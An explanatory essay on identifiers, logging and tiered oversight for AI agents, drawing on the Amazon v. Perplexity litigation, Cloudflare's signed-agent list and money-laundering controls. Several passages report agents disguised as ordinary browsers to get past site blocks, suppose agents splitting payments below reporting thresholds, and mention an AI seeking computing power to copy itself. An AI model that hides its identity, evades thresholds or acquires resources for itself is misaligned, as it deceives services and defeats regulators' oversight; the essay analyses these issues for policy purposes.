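Small deployers can issue IDs, but they will struggle if services also want a certificate. If an audit costs £20,000, a firm with 400 customers has to recover £50 from each, while a firm with 400,000 customers needs only 5p. Each new version of the product may need another audit. Approval by individual shops also favours large companies. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April that the company was in talks with makers of shopping agents, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), but a software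 firm with ten employees is unlikely to get a meeting.

Refusing unidentified agents would disadvantage people for whom the approved agents work badly. A joiner who gives instructions in Welsh may do best with an agent that a local firm has fine-tuned for the language. Fine-tuning changes the system identifier, so a shop that accepts only approved systems would refuse this agent even if the original model were approved. Flanagan imagines needing an agent to navigate websites because of a disability. A shop that refuses that agent in practice refuses the customer. Tests for whether a visitor is human are also hard on disabled people, since some tests judge mouse movements and a person who uses a keyboard or voice commands may make none.

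Services can also unfairly refuse agents that have valid IDs. If IDs carried information about users, services might reject whole groups whose details happened to correlate with fraud. Chan and colleagues compare this with filters for abusive language, which have shown bias against African American English.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important court case so far concerns Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Its assistant can log into a user's shopping account and place orders. When the user gives an instruction, the browser on the user's computer loads the Amazon page. The assistant then sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for where to go next. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026), Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

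Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It says the two companies had agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity then resumed it with Comet's agent disguised as a normal Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon also complains that Comet did not disclose when its agent was shopping for a person and that it sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026).

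Perplexity replies that people may use whatever AI they like, and that its agent does only what a person with a browser would do. It says Amazon sued because of advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's ads (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). That motive is plausible, because Amazon builds its own shopping agents and, as The Business Times notes, could lose sales and advertising revenue if agents shop elsewhere. But Amazon could have that motive and still be right that Perplexity hid its agent.

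In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon, and an appeals panel suspended the order later that month. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw it out. The decision rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that punishes intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The judges held that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon's computers, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. An injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to the passage quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

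The ruling is a narrow victory for users. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the court limited its holding to the meaning of "access" in that law and to the record before it. In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Perplexity therefore escaped liability under one statute, at least for now, but nobody gained a right to have their agent admitted. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users, since Amazon might have claims against them if they are the ones who access it.

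*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined, had warned that Amazon's reading of the law would give companies a "veto power" over how the public uses information on their websites. Amazon still had much of that power after August, through contracts and technical blocks. It used both against Muse in September, with a pop-up telling shoppers that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Search Engine Journal points out that Amazon complained only about Meta, although the conditions bind the shopper.

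Amazon says apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and accept a business's decision not to take part, citing the opt-in rules of food delivery apps. But according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Amazon says its own feature for buying from other brands' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Brands that have never heard of the feature are therefore included by default, though Amazon does not accept being included that way itself.

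The Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing in November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

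A reliable ID on Comet's requests would have settled the argument over whether the agent was disguised. Amazon and Comet's developer would still have disagreed over whether to allow it, because Amazon knew whose agent it was and wanted to exclude it.

### Cloudflare's list

Amazon decides only which agents may use its own site. Cloudflare, by its own count, filters traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, so its decision about an agent can affect access to many sites at once.

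In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare's engineers had set up new websites that forbade all automated visitors, asked Perplexity's search service about them and received detailed answers. They wrote that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from undeclared addresses and were labelled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that it fetches pages to answer users' questions, unlike a crawler that collects pages in bulk, and that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic.

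Later that month Cloudflare introduced a category of "signed agents", whose operators sign their web requests. ChatGPT's agent was among the first. Operators apply to Cloudflare to join, and site owners can then set rules for the category. Some developers objected that a public signing standard does not need one company's list on top of it. Cloudflare says the standard is open and site owners decide whom to admit.

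Both claims are true, but the second depends on owners making a decision. The varnish supplier probably keeps whatever settings came with the service, so Cloudflare's default is in effect the supplier's policy. Cloudflare also sells tools for building agents, so it has an interest in which agents get in.

### What could reduce the harm

The free service that Chan and colleagues suggest for people who run their own agents would work like Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that issues website certificates. Software on a web server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt issues it without charge or paperwork after checking that the applicant controls the domain name. Let's Encrypt reported that the share of page loads using encryption rose from 58% in mid-2017 to 81% in early 2020, though browser warnings also contributed. A similar service could give the workshop owner's home-made agent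 an ID within minutes.

However, a fraudster can collect a thousand free certificates, so suppliers would still want rate limits for agents without a history. A certificate is also useful only if others accept it. Browsers did not trust Let's Encrypt when it began, so it relied on an established certificate company to vouch for it. Free agent IDs would face the same problem, because Cloudflare or Amazon could refuse to accept them.

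If voluntary standards for signing requests let every website check a signature with free software, no single company has to do the checking, and Cloudflare's list becomes a convenience that suppliers can do without. The standards don't stop a shop from refusing an agent it recognises.

Requiring IDs only for a few high-risk services would spare most users the burden. Chan and colleagues mention large financial transactions and services for contacting people, such as telephone lines and crowdwork platforms. A £480 varnish order would presumably need no ID. This would limit only what governments require, so Amazon could still set stricter conditions for its own site.

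Lawmakers could also give deployers credit for compliance when courts decide who pays for a harm. Suppose the supplier shipped twenty of the forty orders, £9,600 of varnish, and never got it back. A 25% reduction in liability for firms whose agents carry valid IDs would save the software firm £2,400 at the supplier's expense, which seems unfair. It would be better to change the burden of proof. A firm whose agent carried no ID would have to show that it was not at fault, while the supplier would have to prove fault against a firm whose agent carried one. If the credit depended on certificates from a few approved auditors, though, those auditors would become gatekeepers themselves.

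None of the four would stop a dominant shop from turning away a properly identified agent because it belongs to a competitor. Preventing that would require the largest services to admit any agent that meets published conditions, and someone would have to judge those conditions. Amazon and Meta already disagree about how safely Muse handles customers' login details. A ban on storing those details could be a sensible safety rule or a way to exclude Muse, and a regulator could not tell which without inspecting how Muse works.

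## Lessons from money-laundering controls and customer checks

Amazon chooses to turn away unidentified agents, but the law requires banks to turn away unidentified people, monitor the customers they accept and report suspicious ones to the government. These rules are meant to catch money laundering, which is disguising the criminal origin of money so that its owner can spend it. In the United States, these duties date from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Most countries now have similar rules, based on standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body the G7 founded in 1989.

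Proposals for AI agents borrow from money-laundering controls. In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues suggest that if an ID contains the results of a know-your-customer (KYC) check, perhaps only government authorities should see those results. They also compare how long an ID stays available with how long banks must keep records. Half a century of banking experience gives some idea of what such checks, records and reports can achieve.

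### How the regime works

If the workshop's owner opened an account at an American bank, the rules would work like this:

1. The bank records his name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and verifies them.
2. If the account belongs to a company, the bank identifies its beneficial owners, the people who own at least 25% of it or control it.
3. Software compares his payments with what the bank expects of a small furniture maker, and staff review the alerts.
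4. The bank files a currency transaction report when he moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and a suspicious activity report if it finds a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. Both go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The bank may not tell him about a suspicious activity report.
5. If he wires $3,000 or more, the bank sends his name, address and account number with the money, and every bank along the way passes them on. This is the travel rule.
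6. The bank keeps its records for five years.

Each part has a counterpart in the proposals for agents, but the comparison fails somewhere in every row.

| Banking rule | Agent counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | A deployer verifies the user, and the agent's ID leads to the deployer | An account lasts for years, an agent instance perhaps for minutes |
| Beneficial ownership | Tracing a subagent to its principal | Founding a company takes paperwork; starting a subagent takes a line of code |
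| Transaction monitoring | Real-time monitoring | A new instance has no history to compare its behaviour with |
| Suspicious activity report | Incident report to a regulator | Nobody has defined suspicious behaviour for agents, and no agency collects the reports |
| Travel rule | Links between IDs, delegation credentials, trace numbers | Banks are licensed and must pass details on; a haulier's website has no such duty |
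| Record retention | Activity logs | A payment record is a few lines; a log can contain the owner's instructions and whole web pages |

If the workshop's purchasing agent gets a new session every working day and starts four subagents each time, a business with one bank account will have 1,250 instances a year. Checking a passport for each one would be impractical, so the check has to apply to the owner, with each instance inheriting the result, as in China's system.

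Identifying beneficial owners has been difficult even for companies. FinCEN began collecting owners' names in a central register in 2024. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Illicit Finance* (2026), a March 2025 rule exempted about 99% of the entities that had been required to report. Searches by the six agencies with pilot access had already dropped sharply in October 2024, amid lawsuits and changes to the programme, and three of those agencies have left the pilot.

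### Who uses the reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports. Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) puts the number of suspicious activity reports in 1996 at just over 60,000.

Many investigators use anti-money-laundering reports, but agencies open only a small share of the cash reports filed. In a survey for GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that agencies had opened only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed in FinCEN's main portal from 2014 to 2023. Of the cases that Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators opened in 2025, 88.6% had a main subject with at least one report on file, but only 11.7% started from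 a report.

These figures are consistent with each other if investigators mostly look up people they already suspect. The 88.6% probably overstates the reports' value, since anyone who regularly banks a lot of cash will have some on file, whether or not they helped the case. Still, the pattern suggests that agent records would be more useful for answering questions after a complaint than as a stream of reports sent to a regulator in advance. A deployer can keep such records without sending them to anyone.

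FinCEN also reports that 91% of the users it surveyed found the data valuable, but warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. Better evidence is scarce because law enforcement agencies usually don't track which reports helped, so FinCEN can't tell the banks that have been filing them for decades, as MeriTalk notes in its account of another GAO report.

### What it costs and what it catches

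GAO estimated the direct costs of compliance at eleven banks in 2018. They ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Judge and Kashyap cite a LexisNexis survey that put the global cost of financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022. LexisNexis sells compliance tools, so it has a reason to favor high estimates. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) gives a global range of $200–400 billion a year.

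FinCEN estimated that one suspicious activity report takes 1.98 hours, while a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. For 4.8 million reports, the total would be about 9.5 million hours by FinCEN's estimate and 103 million by the survey's.

Estimates of the criminal money intercepted are all low:

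| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UN Office on Drugs and Crime, 2011 | 0.2% | Illicit money flows worldwide |
| Europol, 2016 | 1.1% | Criminal profits confiscated in the EU |
| Ronald Pol, 2020 | Under 0.1% | Effect on criminal finances worldwide |
| Europol, later report | 2.2–4.4% | Seizures against yearly profits of nine criminal markets in the EU |

Ronald Pol's paper *Anti-money laundering* (2020) also finds that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. The paper's figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), are about $3 billion intercepted, $3 trillion of criminal income and more than $300 billion in compliance costs.

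The amount recovered can be counted, but criminal income is largely guesswork. Fracassi and colleagues trace the common estimate that criminals launder 2–5% of global GDP each year to the International Monetary Fund in 1998. According to the later Europol report, as quoted by Agence Europe, there are no fully reliable data, and even the report's upper figure for profits, €188 billion, is an underestimate. The European figures also mix frozen and confiscated money, though police can freeze money that a court never confiscates. The Irish Examiner headline *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen* implies that 2.2% was frozen, twice the share confiscated.

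Judge and Kashyap raise a more basic objection to the measure. A system that deterred most laundering would have little left to seize, while an ineffective one could seize large sums if crime were widespread. Pol's ratio has a similar flaw, since it is like judging a police force only by the value of the stolen goods it recovers.

Judge and Kashyap have no doubt that the regime deters laundering better than having no rules would, though they admit that the comparison is speculative. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the evidence and found nothing to show that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. They did find that the system helps authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises, and Judge and Kashyap agree, so this is the best-supported benefit. Fifty years of bank records do not support a promise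 that agent identifiers will reduce fraud.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a payment company screens a million agent transactions, of which 0.1% are abusive. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Abusive | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| All | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

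Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged transactions, about 8%, are abusive. Legitimate transactions outnumber abusive ones 999 to 1, so even a good detector with a small error rate flags far more legitimate transactions than abusive ones.

A detector that caught every abusive transaction would barely raise the share of flagged transactions that are abusive, since 1,000 out of 10,990 is still only 9%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise the share to 47%. A second, independent check that kept 90% of the abusive flagged transactions and 5% of the others would leave about 1,310, 62% of them abusive, but would miss 90 more abusive ones.

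Real banks see something similar. Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large American banks, which in 2017 reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that held for all 640,000, about one alert in 625 would have prompted an inquiry. That figure understates how many alerts were useful, because the banks want lighter rules and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. It is still far below the 8% in the example, which probably assumed too good a detector.

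What the company does with the flags matters more than the exact percentage. If it blocks every flagged transaction, it stops eleven legitimate orders for each abusive one. If staff spend ten minutes on each flag, the flags from a million transactions take about 1,800 hours to review, roughly one person's working year.

Deployers have one advantage over banks. When a joiner deposits $9,000 in cash, the bank can't tell where it came from, but a deployer can check the log to see whether the owner asked for forty tins or the agent got stuck. That would make the second check quick and fairly accurate, but someone would have to read the logs of nearly 10,000 innocent customers for every million transactions.

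### Over-reporting, lost accounts and split payments

Banks can face huge fines for missing a launderer but lose only time by filing a pointless report. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and faced over $3 billion in penalties after failing to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) notes that the bank's programme had remained adequate on paper. It also cites Reuter's view that banks have an incentive to over-report and none to fight laundering. A lawyer at Adams & Reese recalls that many reports concerned unusual but lawful conduct and often left out the context investigators needed.

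Deployers would respond to the same incentives in the same way. If a law punished a software firm for each unreported incident and never for a useless report, the firm would report even trivial errors, such as every duplicate order. FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to reserve enforcement for serious or systemic failures and to judge banks more by outcomes than by procedure. That should weaken the incentive to over-report if somebody can measure the outcomes, which nobody has done so far.

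Banks also drop customers. By the bank lobby's own estimate, one report takes about 21 hours, and that work can cost more than a small account earns in years, so closing the account is cheaper. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of an article by George Pavlidis, institutions often end relationships with higher-risk clients, and rigid rules burden non-profit organisations. Payment companies could likewise find it cheaper to drop self-run and fine-tuned agents than to check them. Judge and Kashyap describe a trilemma between effective controls, civil liberties and access to banking. They think the present system could improve considerably before anyone had to choose among the three.

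Reporting thresholds give people a reason to stay just below them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that banks largely ignored the duty to report cash until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, and so did evasion by customers, who split large sums into several deposits. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Even so, the banks in the 2017 survey that sorted their alerts by type attributed 18% of them to structuring. The $10,000 threshold has not changed since the Treasury set it in 1972. GAO calculates that adjusting it for inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% a year since 2014.

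Software can split payments much faster than a person handling cash. If a rule required an ID only for payments above £500, an agent could spend £48,000 through a hundred subagents that each paid £480. Overseers could see the full sum only by adding up each user's payments, so the agents would need a link to their user. Criminal law might not cover such cases either. Structuring is an offence only if the customer means to evade the report, and an agent told to "avoid delays" could discover on its own that small payments clear faster, without its owner intending any evasion. Wherever the threshold for agents is set, it needs a rule for adding up the payments below it.

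### Two precedents from the stock market

American stock markets already have identifiers for automated traders, assigned to the trader rather than the program. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register and receives a number. The trader gives the number to each of its brokers, who keep it with their records and hand those over when the SEC asks. A firm running a thousand algorithms through five brokers still has one number, which other traders don't see.

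This avoids the problem of short-lived agents, because it doesn't matter how many programs the firm starts or how soon it stops them. But if one of the thousand algorithms goes wrong, the number identifies only the firm, which then has to find the algorithm in its own logs. That would be enough for a payment company worried about fraud, but probably not for a varnish supplier trying to stop forty orders, unless the supplier could reach the firm by phone.

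The Consolidated Audit Trail is a more ambitious database, meant to follow every order in American shares and options from its origin through each change, cancellation and trade, and to tie it to a customer. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build it in 2012, after regulators had taken almost five months to publish their account of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, partly because they had to piece together records from many exchanges and brokers. It is the closest existing system to the full chain of linked records that some researchers want for agents. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020, eight years after the order, even though every participant in the industry was already licensed.

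The database has also been expensive. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, its estimated running cost was around $50 million a year, and by 2024 the cost was roughly $200 million or more. The exchanges and brokers fought over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding plan, finding that the agency had not justified letting the exchanges pass the whole cost to brokers and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. In another lawsuit, filed in 2024, investors argued that collecting everyone's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing violates the Fourth Amendment.

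Privacy objections led the SEC to reduce the personal data that brokers report to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of US stock and options trades. In 2020 it let brokers stop reporting Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it also dropped names, addresses and birth years for most individual American investors. Each investor still has a code that stays the same across brokers, so regulators can see that one person placed a series of suspicious trades through several of them, and can ask a broker for the name when they need it. A register of AI agents could start with this design, which the audit trail reached after a decade of argument, by keeping codes in the shared records and names only with the deployer.

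### Customer checks for computing power

Egan and Heim propose bringing customer checks to AI through the companies that rent out computing power. A cloud company would verify any customer buying enough computing power to train a frontier model, along with the customer's directors and beneficial owners. It would ask what the computing power was for, report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government, and record which customers it accepted or refused. It would not need to look at the customer's data, because it already bills by the hour and can calculate the customer's total use from that.

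Egan and Heim suggest an initial threshold for customer checks at about the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4. That training cost an estimated $50 million, so the checks would affect only a handful of customers, who could easily afford them. This would avoid the heavy costs that money-laundering checks impose on small banks. Customers could still split a project among several providers, and Egan and Heim note that antitrust law may limit how much information competing providers can share.

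The scheme covers computing power used to train models and deliberately excludes power used to run them, so agents mostly fall outside it. A fraudster running a hundred purchasing agents needs only ordinary access to someone else's model and would never come near the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the agents could run with a hundred different providers without losing speed, whereas a large training run needs its chips close together. Egan and Heim mention one case that concerns agents directly, in which an AI system tries to obtain computing power for itself, perhaps to make copies. Checking that every customer is a real legal entity would hinder the system unless it used someone else's account.

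In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The rule rested on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump had signed the other order himself in 2021, so a successor remains possible.

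### Know your agent

Payment companies have moved faster, under the label "know your agent". Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives each a token to use in place of the customer's card number. In September, Google published a protocol in which the customer signs a "mandate" stating what the agent may buy. In October, Visa introduced a scheme in which approved agents sign their requests to shops, similar to the web-standard signatures that Cloudflare checks. Start-ups such as Skyfire sell IDs that tie an agent to a verified business.

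These schemes suit agents better than repeating the bank's identity check would. The workshop's bank verified the owner when he got his card, so the payment network only needs to establish which agent is using the card and within what limits. A token that works only for one registered agent is useless to a thief who copies it. A mandate for "varnish, up to £540" would have stopped most of the forty orders. The token also shows that an agent made the payment, so a regulator could measure the share of purchases made by agents.

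However, an agent that pays through an ordinary browser with a stored card can bypass all this, and a card network's approval list raises the same worries as Cloudflare's. Card networks also have a commercial interest in agents paying by card. Biometric Update reports that the World Bank recommended a similar approach for public services at the November webinar. It advised them to accept only agents that can prove who they are, keep a register of trusted ones, and give each agent its own short-lived credential instead of a citizen's login.

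Knowing whose agent is paying does not show how the agent will behave. For the same reason, banks also monitor accounts after opening them, though this produces many false alarms. None of the payment companies appears to have published how many agent transactions it flags or how many of those turn out to be fraud. They could start counting now, while volumes are small, and share the results with deployers.

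## Matching requirements to autonomy and stakes

Most proposals for visibility share the principle that overseers should collect more information as the risk grows. A three-year timber contract, for example, needs a more detailed record than a £20 order for screws. In their visibility paper, Chan and colleagues apply this principle to identifiers, monitoring and logs, and suggest that agents in financial trading might face monitoring at least as strict as that of human traders. They also use it to limit what overseers collect, since a small risk cannot justify a large loss of privacy.

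Lawyers call this idea proportionality. Courts test it in steps, which He and colleagues borrow to compare identity systems. Applied to a rule that purchasing agents must store every web page they read, the steps would be:

1. Proper purpose: settling disputes over orders is a legitimate aim.
2. Suitability: stored pages can show whether a hidden instruction caused a bad order.
3. Necessity: the rule fails if something less intrusive would do as well.
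4. Balancing: the benefit has to outweigh whatever intrusion remains.

The rule probably fails at step 3 for the screws, because the order form and the supplier's confirmation would settle nearly any dispute, but it may pass for a £60,000 timber contract.

The test does not include a way to measure risk. Chan and colleagues offer several options without settling the trade-offs between them. They suggest identifying high-risk agents by testing them or by looking at the field they work in, but these methods can disagree. Testing might rate a very capable agent that only orders screws as riskier than a less capable one that answers a hospital's phones, while their fields would suggest the opposite. It is also unclear who should measure the risk, and whether to do so once before release or again at each action.

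### How much the agent does alone

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by what is left for the user to do. The purchasing agent could work at any of their five levels:

| Level | User's role | With the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner plans and buys; the agent looks up prices when he asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and he can take over any of the agent's tasks |
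| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and buys, and asks for his preferences; he can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to him only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires his consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; he can read the log and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish it from the agent's capability and from what its tools allow it to do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy, while one with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has less. An overseer who knows which model an agent uses therefore knows little about how autonomous the agent is.

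An agent's level of autonomy also depends on its settings and its user's habits, which can change while the software stays the same. With a £500 approval limit, the workshop's agent works at level 4 for orders above the limit and, in effect, at level 5 for orders below it. If the owner raises the limit to £50,000 or approves every request without reading it, the agent handles nearly all orders at level 5. Feng and colleagues note that when a user can unlock a risky action with one simple approval, a level 4 agent carries much the same risk as a level 5 agent.

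Overseers can look for signs that people are approving an agent's actions out of habit. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends tracking how often people overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. An owner who has approved 300 orders in a row, each within two seconds, is in practice only an observer.

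Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Evaluators would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it succeeded often enough, they would rate it level 5. Otherwise they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passed. This test measures how much help an agent needs, which is a reasonable basis for a ceiling, but someone would still have to check the settings in use to see how much help the agent gets once a firm has sold it.

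Any rule that refers to an autonomy level also has to name the scale, because scales can use the same term differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one scale in which a "consultant" is the AI system at level 2 and another, by Feng and colleagues, in which it is the user at level 3.

### How much harm a mistake can do

Autonomy affects how likely a mistake is to go unnoticed, and the stakes determine how much harm it does. In their paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues list several triggers for closer attention: large transactions, heavy use of computing power, many subagents and control of many physical systems at once. They reason that such influence may do no harm in itself but makes any failure worse. In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues single out financial transactions and contact with real people. IMDA also considers whether anyone can undo the action.

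| Trigger | Who can observe it | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Payment size | The payment company | Forty orders of £480 cost £19,200, but each is below a £500 trigger |
| Contact with people | The telephone or email provider | A reminder about a dental appointment counts as much as a scam call |
| Critical infrastructure | The operator | It can miss an agent that orders spare parts for a power station |
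| Irreversible action | Often only the counterparty | A varnish order is easy to cancel until the van leaves |
| Number of subagents | Each deployer, for its own agents | A hundred subagents comparing prices may be harmless; one with the bank login may not be |

Reversibility probably tracks the stakes most closely, because a mistake that can be undone usually does little harm. It is also the hardest trigger to determine from a record, since it can depend on when a supplier loads a van. Payment size is easy to observe, so regulators will be tempted to rely on it. No single party can observe all five triggers, so each rule would have to apply to whichever party can observe its trigger.

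Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) propose a way to combine the triggers in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. An organisation scores its own agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, control over other agents and the scale of potential harm. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, as does level 5 autonomy. Averaging the scores would hide a single 3, because an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s averages only 1.17.

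The drawback of this caution is that it puts many agents in the higher tiers. Liu and colleagues scored seven typical kinds of agent and rated four as high risk, three as medium and none as low. Even a tool that suggests code as a programmer types was rated medium.

The result also depends on who fills in the form. Liu and colleagues rated agents that buy and pay as medium risk, partly because they scored these agents 1 for authority to act. On their own scale, a 1 is for agents that only read or advise, and a 3 is for agents with full authority to carry out transactions. If the workshop's software firm followed the scale literally, its agent would be in the highest tier. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as illustrative and admit that scoring is subjective. A firm that would face heavier duties in the highest tier has a reason to score its agent 1.

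### Which actions leave a name behind

After judging the risk, an overseer has to decide which of the agent's actions should leave a verified record of its identity. This set of actions has been called the "accountability surface". At one extreme, no action leaves such a record. An agent could instead prove its identity either once per session, when it connects, or at every call that requires accountability. At the other extreme, it also signs every message.

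Finer records make it easier to attribute an action and to stop an agent. Suppose the varnish supplier's site checks the agent's credential only when the agent connects, and the issuer revokes the credential after the fifth of forty orders. The other 35 still go through because the session is open. If the site checks the credential at every order, the sixth fails. Signing each message matters mainly in negotiations, where the parties may later dispute whether the agent wrote "we accept £45 a tin".

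The drawback is that, within one service, the same agent identifier links all the agent's proofs over time, as He and colleagues point out. Suppose the workshop's agent visits the varnish supplier on 250 days a year, opens 20 pages each time and orders twice a month. Proofs on orders alone would give the supplier 24 linked records a year, which would add little to what it knows from its invoices. Proofs on every page request would give it 5,000. The supplier could then work out which products the agent considered and rejected, and perhaps that the agent checks varnish prices more often when the workshop is running low.

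Which actions are recorded can therefore matter more than how detailed the records are. The system from He and colleagues applies the requirement to individual calls, but only for services that demand accountability. The decision is then up to the services, which may want the 5,000 records for marketing. To protect the workshop, a rule would have to limit when a service may ask for an ID, as well as when an agent must show one.

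### An illustration at three levels

The table below applies these ideas to three versions of the purchasing agent. Its requirements are illustrative and are not set by any law or published proposal.

| | Suggests orders | Places orders within a cap of £1,500 a month | Negotiates contracts through subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Level 1 or 2 | Level 4 | Level 4 if the owner signs each contract, otherwise 5 |
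| Identifier | None on the order, which the owner places himself | Instance identifier and the software firm's contact details, on orders and payments only | The same for the agent and every subagent, with links between them |
| Record detail | The suggestion and the prices behind it | For each order, the proposal, limit check, submitted form and confirmation | Also every offer sent or received, each subagent's authority, and dated changes to limits |
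| Retention | 30 days, or less if the owner chooses | Order details for a year; web pages for 30 days unless someone disputes the order | The length of the contract plus six years |
| Access | The owner | The owner, the firm's fault staff, the supplier for its own orders, and regulators for totals | Also the other party for its own negotiation, and investigators with outside approval |

An agent that only suggests orders does not need an ID because its owner decides what to buy. The supplier is in the same position as if the owner had read a catalogue. The supplier's website may still receive many automated visits, but a rate limit deals with those.

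The cap in the middle column reduces the stakes more than any record does, because it would stop the runaway varnish orders at the fourth. Lighter requirements for capped agents would give firms a reason to set caps. The six-year period for the contracts matches the time limit for most contract claims in England.

### Tiered rules that exist

The EU's AI Act classifies risk mainly by a system's purpose, using categories the legislature set in advance. Its list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment (such as hiring tools), and access to essential services such as credit. The list does not include an agent that commits the workshop to buying £60,000 of timber, however much autonomy it has.

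Autonomy plays a small part. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only limited work, such as a narrow or preparatory task, and does not materially influence decisions, unless it profiles people. The company that makes the system makes the initial judgment about whether it is exempt. When the European Commission considers adding uses to the list, it must also consider how autonomously a system acts and how easily people can reverse the outcome. An advantage of the list is that most firms can find out whether it covers them without scoring anything.

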